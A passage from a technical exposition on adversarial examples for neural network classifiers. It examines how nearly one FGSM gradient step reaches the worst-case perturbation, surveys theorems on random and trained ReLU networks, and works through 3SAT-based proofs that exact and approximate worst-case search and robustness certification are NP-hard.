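One FGSM step often produces a wrong label, which is part of the evidence that it can come close to the worst case. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (in which each unit returns the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of the test images after one step, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This result doesn't show whether a longer search would have caused errors on the remaining 10.6%, or how much higher the loss could have gone.

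Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten scores against ε. The plotted scores formed visibly straight pieces, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Straight pieces were expected, since a maxout network's scores are piecewise linear along every line, but their length is informative. However, the plot covers only one line through one image. The second invented loss above is also perfectly straight from the starting point to the FGSM corner, but its higher peak is on the other side.

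Goodfellow and colleagues' remaining evidence is transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. They made examples with a deep maxout network and tested them on a shallow linear classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre. When the maxout network and the second model both made a mistake, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They conclude that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, though they concede that this does not explain every mistake. A direction that fools two models need not be the worst direction for either, so transfer is weak evidence about how close FGSM comes to the maximum.

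Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples. An invented example shows why the objection is serious. Suppose each data point has 784 inputs. The first is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the rest are always 0. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0, 0, …) makes no errors and withstands any ε below 1. A classifier with weights (1, 1, 1, …) gives the same scores on all the data but fails once ε exceeds 1/784, or about 0.0013. Both are exactly linear, so something other than linearity must explain why one is fragile. But FGSM finds the worst-case input for both. The objection therefore weakens the linear account of why adversarial examples exist, but does not settle whether one step finds them.

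In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the data. As *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises their argument, ordinary training picks up features that predict the label well but that an imperceptible change can alter, and relying on these features leads to adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, note that this explanation does not in itself rule out near-linearity. For example, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study linear classifiers on data that combine features of differing robustness, with an attacker whose ellipsoidal budget allows larger changes in some directions than in others. The features determine how vulnerable the classifier is, yet the worst change still has an exact formula and needs no search.

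### Theorems about networks with random weights

Before training, a network has random weights, and mathematicians can prove results about it that they cannot currently prove about trained networks. These theorems concern classifiers that answer yes or no according to the sign of a score. The size of a change to the input is its Euclidean length, and each step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. An input with d coordinates, each of size about 1, has length about √d.

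Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, consider fully connected ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, each far narrower than the one before. They prove that, for any fixed input, following the gradient flips the sign of the network's output with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows. The change needed is about 1/√d of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors. Even a random linear classifier requires a change of about that size. The proof covers gradient flow, the limit of ever smaller steps, and gradient descent with sufficiently small steps, but not a single large step.

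Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one step is enough when the network has one hidden layer. Their argument rests on three facts, each true with high probability:

- The score is of ordinary size, around 1, however large d is.
- The gradient's length is also around 1.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

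A step of constant length in the right direction therefore changes the score by a constant amount, which is enough to flip its sign. If d is 10,000, the input has length 100, and a step of length 3 is 3% of that. The theorem for ReLUs requires the number of hidden units to be somewhat larger than d but less than exponential in d^0.24. For smooth units, the number only has to be less than exponential in d.

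Bubeck and colleagues also ran the attack on random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output in all 10,000 trials. However, the search allowed step sizes up to 20, and with 50 inputs such a step can be longer than the input. The smallest step size needed stayed roughly constant, on average, as the networks grew, which is a better confirmation of the theorem.

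Montanari and Wu remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function, including ones whose slope jumps. They can do this because they prove only that the score is nearly linear along the gradient's direction, whereas the earlier proofs control the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Daniely and Mehalel extend the one-step result to random versions of the convolutional networks commonly used for images in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). They prove that one step of constant length flips the sign with probability at least 95%. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths change, and smooth activation functions, but they conjecture that it also holds for ReLUs.

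All these theorems guarantee a wrong label, which only requires the score to cross zero. Most of the proofs do not locate the worst-case input, where the score goes furthest past zero. Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient never becomes too short near the input, so following it must eventually push the score across zero, but this does not limit the score elsewhere. Montanari and Wu leave open what happens in directions other than the gradient's.

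The estimates of Bubeck and colleagues imply that the gradient step that fools a random network with one hidden layer is also close to the worst case, as long as its Euclidean length R is much smaller than √d, though their theorem does not state this. When R is that small, the gradient hardly changes anywhere within distance R, so the argument at the start of this section applies with Euclidean lengths in place of the max norm. The gradient step therefore changes the score by nearly as much as any step of length R could.

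### From random to trained networks

Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, warn that properties of random networks may not hold after training. The one-step theorem still holds if training hardly moves the weights. This is called lazy training, and very wide networks can fit their data this way. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units in which each unit's weights end up within a constant divided by √m of their random starting values. They show that, with high probability over the starting values, one gradient step flips the answer on a given input for all such networks at once, whatever the training method. This includes adversarial training, if the weights stay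 that close.

The theorem requires m to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For an MNIST image, with d = 784, the lower limit is about 8.8 million units. If the constant is 1, the upper limit is about 140, so no network of that input size qualifies. The theorem is about extremely large d. In experiments, Wang and colleagues find that changes of the predicted size fool trained networks, which suggests that the conclusion holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. They also find that accuracy under attack rises when the weights are free to move further from their starting values. Training in practice is often not lazy, so this finding limits how far the theorem can explain ordinary networks.

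Vardi and colleagues drop the lazy assumption and allow any width, but they need a small training set whose points are nearly at right angles to one another. They prove that if gradient flow drives the training loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer to zero, the network ends up fragile, even though a robust network that fits the same data exists. The sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, gives a single direction in which a small change fools the network on every training point. An attacker could compute this direction from the data without using the network's gradient. They don't prove that this change is the most harmful one or that a gradient step would find it.

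Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite proofs that gradient flow finds robust networks for some clustered data and fragile ones in other settings. They add a case with two ReLUs and two training points in which gradient descent approaches the most robust solution, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. These results concern the distance to the nearest adversarial example and do not settle whether one gradient step would reach it.

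For a particular trained network, one can instead measure how linear the loss is. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) do this with γ, the largest error of the straight-line estimate in the box. They tracked γ on CIFAR-10 while training networks against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps and a budget of 8 colour levels. It was around 10 when the attacks used one or two steps and around 0.1 when they used four or more.

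By the bound above, FGSM could fall short of the worst-case loss by about 20 in the first case and by about 0.2 in the second. Guessing evenly among ten labels gives a log loss of 2.3, so a limit of 20 guarantees nothing useful, while a limit of 0.2 would mean that FGSM comes fairly close to the worst case. The large values are consistent with the collapse that one-step training can cause. The small values are less certain, because Qin and colleagues estimated γ with a 50-step gradient search, which can miss the largest error. Their measured value is therefore only a lower bound on γ, and twice that value is not a proven limit on the shortfall.

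Qin and colleagues then trained networks to keep γ small and attacked them with increasing strength. Accuracy fell from 54.2% under a weak attack of 20 steps to 51.1% under their strongest attack. For a comparable network with ordinary adversarial training, it fell from 56.8% to 48.8%. The weak attack overestimated accuracy by less for the network with the straighter loss, as the bound would suggest, though even this attack took far more than one step.

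Measures of linearity that take less computation are less reliable. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the average linearity error over random changes of up to 4 colour levels to 10,000 ImageNet images. The error was about a hundred times smaller in two robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. But an average over random points can be tiny even if the loss bends sharply towards a few corners of the allowed range of changes, and the worst case may be at one of those corners.

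*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) measures the error only at the point where the FGSM step lands. This takes one more forward pass once the gradient is known, and it detects overshooting. On the first invented loss, the error at that point is 1.5. On the second, it is zero even though FGSM misses the maximum by 0.6, because the bend is on the side that the step does not reach. Ruling out such a bend requires knowing γ for the whole box, and computing γ exactly itself requires finding the maximum of a function with many creases.

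## Why finding the exact worst case is NP-hard

Finding the highest loss or margin in the box for a ReLU network means maximising a function with many creases. Those creases can encode a logic puzzle called 3SAT, so a method that always found the maximum quickly would also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

### 3SAT and reductions

A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that are each true or false. Each clause joins three parts with "or", and each part is a variable or its negation. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the three parts true. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment satisfies every clause. The 3SAT problem is to decide whether a given formula is satisfiable.

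Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with four variables and three clauses:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂), (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂), (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Setting X₀, X₁ and X₂ to true and X₃ to false satisfies all three clauses. Setting everything to false fails the first. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, and ten of them satisfy every clause here. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, too many to try. Checking an assignment is quick, but 3SAT is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds a satisfying assignment or shows that none exists.

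A reduction shows that maximising a network's output over a box of inputs is at least as hard as 3SAT. It quickly converts any 3SAT formula into a neural network and a box, such that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the network's output reaches a certain value somewhere in the box. Anyone with a fast way to find the maximum could then solve 3SAT quickly by building the network, maximising its output and checking whether the maximum reaches that value. The conversion has to go from formulas to networks, because the reverse would show only that the network problem is no harder than 3SAT.

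### A network that encodes a formula

Sälzer and Lange's network has one input for each variable, one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output. The value 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The inputs can also take any value in between, so the network has to make those values unattractive. For each variable it uses two ReLUs, which add up to the distance from ½:

max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½) = |xᵢ − ½|

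On the range from 0 to 1, this distance is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only at 0 and at 1.

Each clause gets one more ReLU, whose output the network subtracts as a penalty. Inside it is 1 minus the sum of the clause's three parts, where a plain variable contributes xᵢ and a negated one contributes 1 − xᵢ. When every input is 0 or 1, the sum counts the true parts. The penalty is then 1 if no part is true and 0 otherwise. (Sälzer and Lange swap these two cases in their explanation, but their formula is right.) For the example, the output is

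F(x) = |x₀ − ½| + |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½|
− max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)
− max(0, 1 − (1 − x₀) − x₁ − (1 − x₂))
− max(0, 1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − x₃).

The table evaluates F at six points of the box.

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances from ½ | Penalties for the three clauses | Output F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| (0.9, 1, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.9 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
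| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.5 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A formula with n variables and m clauses gives a network with 2n + m ReLUs, or 11 in the example. A program can build the network in about the time it takes to read the formula, which is fast enough for a reduction.

Without the penalties, we could easily maximise the distances one input at a time, as with the ten-term loss in the previous section. With the penalties, this doesn't work, because each penalty depends on three inputs and most variables appear in several clauses. Changing one input to cancel a penalty can therefore create another.

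### Both directions of the proof

The theorem is that the maximum of F over the box [0, 1]ⁿ is n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. F never exceeds n/2, because each of the n distances is at most ½ and the penalties can only lower the total.

Suppose first that some assignment satisfies every clause. Let xᵢ be 1 if the i-th variable is true and 0 if it is false. Every distance is then ½ and every penalty is 0, so F equals n/2.

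For the other direction, suppose F equals n/2 at some point of the box. If any input were strictly between 0 and 1, its distance from ½ would be less than ½, and F would be less than n/2 because no other term could make up the difference. Every input is therefore 0 or 1. The distances then add up to n/2, so all the penalties must be 0. If we read 1 as true and 0 as false, each clause has at least one true part, so the assignment satisfies every clause.

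The proof leaves open how close to n/2 the output can come when the formula is not satisfiable. If it could come within a hair's breadth, the hardness might be only a matter of telling nearly equal numbers apart. A further short calculation rules this out for formulas whose clauses each contain three different variables. Take any point x in the box and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let dᵢ be the distance that input i moves. The sum of the distances from ½ is then n/2 minus the sum of all the dᵢ. The rounded point is an assignment, so it fails some clause. All three parts of that clause are false after rounding, so at x itself they add up to the dᵢ of the three variables involved. Call this sum D. The clause's penalty is max(0, 1 − D), and the distances have already cost at least D. Together they cost at least 1, so

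F(x) ≤ n/2 − 1 everywhere in the box.

The maximum is therefore either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, so a solver that found it to within 0.4 would still decide 3SAT.

### FGSM on this network

Suppose an attacker wants to raise F, starts at the point where every input is ½, and has a budget of ε = ½. The box of allowed inputs is then all of [0, 1]ⁿ.

FGSM does not move from the centre, because the gradient it computes there is zero. The three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause ReLU is off and has slope 0. The two ReLUs for each variable are exactly at their creases, where the slope is undefined and software has to choose a value. If it chooses 0, both ReLUs contribute nothing to the gradient. If it chooses 1, they contribute −1 and +1, which cancel. The sign of the gradient is therefore zero under either convention. The centre is a local minimum of F, and moving any input slightly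 in either direction would raise the output.

A random start lets the attack move. Suppose each input starts within 1/6 of the centre, which keeps all the clause ReLUs off. The slope for an input is then +1 if it started above ½ and −1 if it started below. A step of ½, followed by clipping to the box, takes the attack to the nearest corner. From (0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.49) it reaches (1, 1, 1, 0), where F is 2. From (0.51, 0.48, 0.53, 0.49) it reaches (1, 0, 1, 0), where F is 1 because that corner fails the second clause.

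The clauses don't affect where the attack lands, because their ReLUs are off at the start. The random offsets determine the assignment FGSM picks, so the attack amounts to a random guess. In the example, 10 of the 16 corners are satisfying assignments, so a guess succeeds 62.5% of the time. If a formula with 50 variables has only one satisfying assignment, a guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

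Starting further from the centre switches some clause ReLUs on, so the slopes depend on the formula. This can help the attack or leave it stuck. At (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) in the example, the first clause's penalty is on. Raising x₀ would lower that penalty at a rate of 1 but also bring x₀ closer to ½ at a rate of 1, so the slope of F in x₀ is 0. The slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 0 for the same reason. Only x₃ has a nonzero slope, and lowering x₃ to 0 raises F from 0.9 to 1.0. PGD then stays on a flat region at half the true maximum, however many steps it takes.

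### How many clauses a fast method can meet

A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A clause on three different variables fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8.

A fast method can also guarantee this share without relying on chance, by setting the variables one at a time. For each one, it calculates how many clauses a random setting of the remaining variables would meet on average, once with the variable true and once with it false, and keeps the value with the higher average. The average never falls, so the final assignment meets at least 7/8 of the clauses.

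For some formulas, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses. One example uses three variables and consists of all eight clauses that contain each variable once, plain or negated. Every assignment fails exactly one of them. But this formula is not satisfiable, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method that beats 7/8 on satisfiable formulas.

Håstad (2002) proved in *Some optimal inapproximability results* that no fast method can guarantee this unless P = NP. The lecture slides *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems* state the theorem as a promise problem. The formula is guaranteed either to be satisfiable or to have no assignment that satisfies more than 7/8 of its clauses plus some small fixed fraction. Deciding which of the two is true is NP-hard, however small that fraction is.

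This limits what a fast method can guarantee. Suppose one always met at least 89% of the clauses when the formula was satisfiable. Given a formula that either is satisfiable or allows at most 88%, we could run the method and count the clauses its assignment meets. The formula would be satisfiable exactly when the count reached 89%, so the method would have solved an NP-hard problem. In the slides, 3SAT is called "approximation resistant" because beating the trivial method is NP-hard.

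The theorem applies to any attack on these networks if we round the input it returns to the nearest corner and read that corner as an assignment. Unless P = NP, for any fixed ε > 0, no deterministic polynomial-time attack, whether it takes one step or many, can satisfy at least a 7/8 + ε fraction of the clauses in every satisfiable formula. Such an attack can therefore guarantee no more in the worst case than FGSM achieves on average by guessing, though it may do much better on particular formulas.

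The limit applies to the number of clauses met, which differs from the network's output. At a corner, the output F is n/2 minus the number of clauses that the assignment fails. For a satisfiable formula with 100 variables, the maximum output is 50. If the formula has 100 clauses and a guess meets 7/8 of them, the output is 37.5, or 75% of the maximum. If it has 400 clauses, meeting 7/8 of them gives an output of 0. Limits on how closely a fast method can approximate the output therefore need separate proofs.

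### Guessing which ReLUs are on

The problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as 3SAT. Showing that it is no harder requires showing that it is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. Here, a "yes" answer means that some input in the box makes the output reach a given value.

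To prove a "yes" answer, Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. They don't use the input itself, even though one forward pass would check it, because inputs are real numbers and nothing so far rules out that every input that works has far too many digits to write down.

Once the states are fixed, no creases remain. For a ReLU with input z, the list adds one of two pairs of conditions:

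- on: z ≥ 0, and the output equals z
- off: z ≤ 0, and the output equals 0

All of these are linear, and so are the limits of the box and the condition on the output. Maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions is a linear program, which can be solved exactly and quickly. If the network reaches the required height anywhere in the box, the states of the ReLUs at that point form a list that works. Conversely, any solution of the linear program is an input that puts the ReLUs in the states on the list.

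In the 3SAT example, one possible list has x₀, x₁ and x₂ at or above ½, x₃ at or below ½ and all three clause ReLUs off. F then reduces to x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1. The clause conditions become x₀ + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₀ + x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ + x₃. The linear program returns (1, 1, 1, 0), where F = 2.

The two-input network from the first section is small enough that we can go through every list. Its margin was 2A + 2B − 0.6, where A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₂ − x₁). The budget was 0.1 around the input (0.50, 0.45).

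| A | B | Where this happens | Highest margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ | −0.1 |
| off | on | x₂ ≥ x₁ | −0.3 |
| on | on | x₁ = x₂ | −0.6 |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | −0.6 |

The highest of the four values is the exact worst case, and because it is below zero, the table is also a certificate. Bounding A and B separately gave 0.2 for the same box, which is above zero and so could not certify it.

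The hard part of exact search is therefore choosing the list. A stable ReLU needs no guess, but k unstable ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ lists, each with its own linear program. For 20 unstable ReLUs, that is up to about a million programs, which a computer can solve. For 300, it is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

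In the previous section, unstable ReLUs also limited how far FGSM could fall short of the worst case, so a smaller perturbation budget tends to make FGSM more reliable and exact search faster.

An exact solver may not need to check all 2ᵏ lists, because many may describe no point in the box. The 3SAT example has 11 unstable ReLUs and so 2,048 lists. But the two ReLUs for one variable are never both positive, and ignoring lists that set both to "on" leaves 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. Discarding such lists early can save a lot of work. NP-hardness implies only that, unless P = NP, no way of discarding lists makes an exact solver fast for every network.

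### Repairs to the original proof

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated that the problem their exact solver handles is NP-complete. They tested the solver on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The problem is more general than the search for an adversarial example. Given a network and a list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the task is to decide whether some input meets them all. Sälzer and Lange call this reachability.

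In the appendix, Katz and colleagues also start from 3SAT. Each clause has a node that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three parts. When every input is 0 or 1, the node returns 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. A final node adds these outputs, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

The trouble comes from inputs between 0 and 1, because linear conditions on the inputs cannot single out the two end points. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude the middle of the range with an extra piece of network for each variable. For a small tolerance t, it computes

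max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t),

and they required the result to lie between 0 and t. They describe it as straightforward to show that this holds only when x is within t of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both ReLUs are off and the result is 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes the test for any t up to ½.

The error is serious because the construction would return "yes" for every formula, including the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula. When every input is ½, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause node returns 1 and the total equals the number of clauses.

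Sälzer and Lange replaced the extra piece with |x − ½| − ½ and required it to equal 0, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. The one-hidden-layer network above uses the same idea but combines all the conditions into a single output.

They also found the gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but didn't show that a suitable input with few enough digits exists. The argument with linear programs also fills this gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the program. So if any satisfying input exists, one of polynomial length does, and it can serve as the proof, as Katz and colleagues proposed.

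Sälzer and Lange (2021) report in an earlier version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that Katz and colleagues had meanwhile published an extended paper. It repaired the 3SAT construction in a slightly different way but still lacked the bound on the size of the input. A separate proof by Ruan and colleagues had a related flaw. It treated every negative number as "false", but adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1, and only the first is still negative. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem, and their repairs leave its statement unchanged.

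### From reachability to adversarial examples

The hardness of reachability does not by itself show that finding adversarial examples is hard, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Reachability allows any linear conditions on inputs and outputs, whereas an attacker searches only a box centred on one input and needs only a different label.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier gives a different label to any input within a given max-norm distance of the original. They extend the result to other ways of measuring the change and to attacks that aim for one chosen label.

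Their proof is another reduction from 3SAT. Every value in the original input is ½, and the budget is ½. A value above ½ counts as true, and any other value counts as false. The classifier returns label 1 if the resulting assignment satisfies every clause and the input is not the original one, and label 0 otherwise. The original input therefore gets label 0, and an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

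To turn a value into true or false, the network needs a function that jumps from 0 to 1. A ReLU network cannot jump, but it can climb steeply:

step(x) = (max(0, x) − max(0, x − μ)) / μ

This is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x ≥ μ. Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits and that different inputs are always at least some minimum distance apart. If μ is chosen to match that spacing, no value lands on the slope between 0 and μ. Most image formats and the usual floating-point numbers satisfy the assumption. The assumption also immediately implies that the problem is in NP, because an adversarial example takes no more bits to write down than the original input.

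The same conclusion holds for real-valued inputs, using the one-hidden-layer network and no step function. Let the margin of the wrong label be F(x) − n/2 + ½. At the centre of the box F is 0, so for two or more variables the margin is negative and the classifier labels the centre correctly. If the formula is satisfiable, the margin reaches +½ at some corner. If it isn't, F is at most n/2 − 1, so the margin is at most −½ throughout the box. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

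Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for budgets much smaller than ½. A budget of ½ lets every pixel change from mid-grey to black or white, which is far more than practical attacks allow. For a smaller budget, rescaling the first layer's weights and constants can stretch a narrow range of pixel values around ½ to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The rescaled network then responds to inputs in the narrow range exactly as the original responds to inputs in the whole range. For a budget of 8 colour levels out of 255, the stretch is a factor of about 16.

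Certification is the same question with the answers swapped, since a certificate exists exactly when an adversarial example doesn't. Marro and Lombardi conclude that deciding whether a classifier is robust at a given input is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is an adversarial example. No general kind of short proof is known for "yes" answers. If one existed for this problem, every coNP problem would have one too, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. If they are, then in any fixed proof system some robust networks have only certificates so long that even a solver that guessed perfectly would take impractically long to write one down.

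These proofs use networks designed to be hard, and a trained image classifier might not contain anything like a 3SAT formula. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings, and that average-case results remain very difficult to prove.

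## Complexity of approximate answers, simpler networks and robust training

A tester often doesn't need the exact worst case. A distance accurate to within a factor of two would be useful, and so would an exact method that works only for simple networks. Most of these relaxed versions of the problem are also NP-hard.

### Approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Suppose a fast program guarantees that no adversarial example lies within a radius r. If the nearest one is at distance r₀, the program's answer is off by a factor of r₀/r. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved a limit on this factor when distance is measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks towards zero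 as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. The limit also applies to attacks, which overestimate the distance, because dividing an estimate that is at most α times too high by α gives a radius that is at most α times too low.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. Earlier work had shown that approximating the smallest cover of n elements within (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard. Weng and colleagues build a network with one input u for each of the d sets. Every input starts at 0, and raising it to 1 means choosing that set. With δ = 1/d, the network first computes for each input

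t = max(0, u − 1 + δ) − max(0, δ − u),

which is positive only when u is above 1 − δ. For each element, it then takes the largest t among the sets that contain the element. The output is the smallest of these values over all elements, so it is positive exactly when the chosen sets cover everything.

With elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}, the output at (0, 0, 0) is −1/3. At (1, 1, 0) it is +1/3, because the first two sets cover all four elements. At (1, 0, 1) it is −1/3 again, because element 4 is not covered. The two chosen inputs only have to rise just above 2/3, so the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 4/3. In general, the distance is 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover, so a method that approximates the distance also approximates the size of the smallest cover.

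In the theorem's statement, n is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements. The network has more ReLUs than elements, since each maximum or minimum needs its own ReLU, as in max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). If there are at most nᶜ ReLUs for some constant c, the logarithm of their number is at most c ln n. The factor may therefore be smaller by a constant multiple when written in terms of the number of ReLUs, but it still grows without limit.

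This construction gives no information about the max norm. Raising every input by the same amount changes the max norm no more than raising one input by that amount, so an attacker can choose all the sets, and the distance is always 1 − 1/d.

Two changes to the 3SAT network from the previous section fill the gap. Its margin was F − n/2 + ½, and its starting point was the centre of the box, where every input is ½. The first change adds two ReLUs per input, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which clip each value to the range from 0 to 1 before the rest of the network receives it. If the formula is satisfiable, there is an adversarial example within a distance of ½. If it isn't, the margin is at most −½ at every input, however far away. The second change adds one more ReLU, which switches on only after the first input has risen by more than R. With a large enough weight on this ReLU, an adversarial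 example always exists, but only beyond distance R when the formula is unsatisfiable. A method that was accurate to within any factor below 2R would then decide 3SAT. Since R can be as large as 2ⁿ and still take only about n bits to write down, no polynomial-time method can give a useful guarantee on the max-norm distance for all networks unless P = NP. The same network gives a factor of 2R/n for the ℓ1 distance, which is far larger than ln n.

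### Approximating the highest output

An attacker with a fixed budget wants a high loss rather than a short distance. In the previous section, a fast method was guaranteed to meet 7/8 of the clauses, but this did not guarantee a fixed share of the network's maximum output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a different one-hidden-layer network, in which meeting 7/8 of the clauses does guarantee a fixed share of the maximum output.

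Each clause gets four ReLUs. As before, the clause has three parts, xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. Three ReLUs each measure how far one part is above ½, and the network adds ⅔ of each result to its output. The fourth measures how far the average of the three parts is above ⅓, and the network subtracts this. At a corner of the box where k of the three parts are true, the first three ReLUs together add k/3. The fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1, and nothing if k is 0. The clause therefore adds ⅓ if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if it does not.

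Soltanalian also proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum over the whole box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses in the formula that one assignment can satisfy. Håstad's theorem then applies to the output, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum greater than 7/8. The method that sets the variables one at a time guarantees 7/8, so this limit is exact for these networks.

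The guarantee reveals little about whether an attack changes the label, because that depends on the sign of a margin. Soltanalian subtracts 19m/60 from the output. The maximum is then m/60 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −m/60 if no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of the clauses. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so a fast method cannot even guarantee the right sign.

FGSM can do much worse than 7/8 here, even on a trivial formula. Suppose every clause contains only plain variables, as in (X or Y or Z). Setting every variable to true satisfies all the clauses and gives the maximum output of m/3. An attack with ε = ½ starts at the centre, where the output is −m/6. The first three ReLUs of each clause are at their creases there, and common software gives them a slope of 0. Only the subtracted ReLU has a nonzero slope, so FGSM lowers every input to 0, which gives an output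 of 0 and satisfies no clauses. If the software used a slope of 1 at the creases, FGSM would raise every input to 1 and reach the maximum.

### Fewer layers, connections and weight values

Even networks with one hidden layer and very simple weights can be hard. Soltanalian gives an example based on a graph, a set of points with lines (edges) joining some of them. Each point i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge has two ReLUs:

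max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The output is the sum over all edges. It is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum with every input at one end of its range. These inputs split the points into two groups, and the output counts the edges between the groups. Finding the split with the most such edges is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT. Every weight in this network is −1, 0 or 1, no ReLU has more than two inputs, and there are no added constants. The two-input network in the first section is the same network for a graph with a single edge, apart from its scale and a constant.

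Sälzer and Lange show that the particular values −1, 0 and 1 do not matter. For any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability stays NP-hard when every weight and constant is −c, 0 or d. The truth values can then no longer be 0 and 1, so they use the function

d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx),

which is zero only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two points stand for true and false. Their network has eight layers, because it builds the other numbers it needs by passing values through chains of units that each multiply by −c. Even the value 0 is unnecessary when the two remaining values are −c and c, although the proof then needs more complicated conditions on the inputs.

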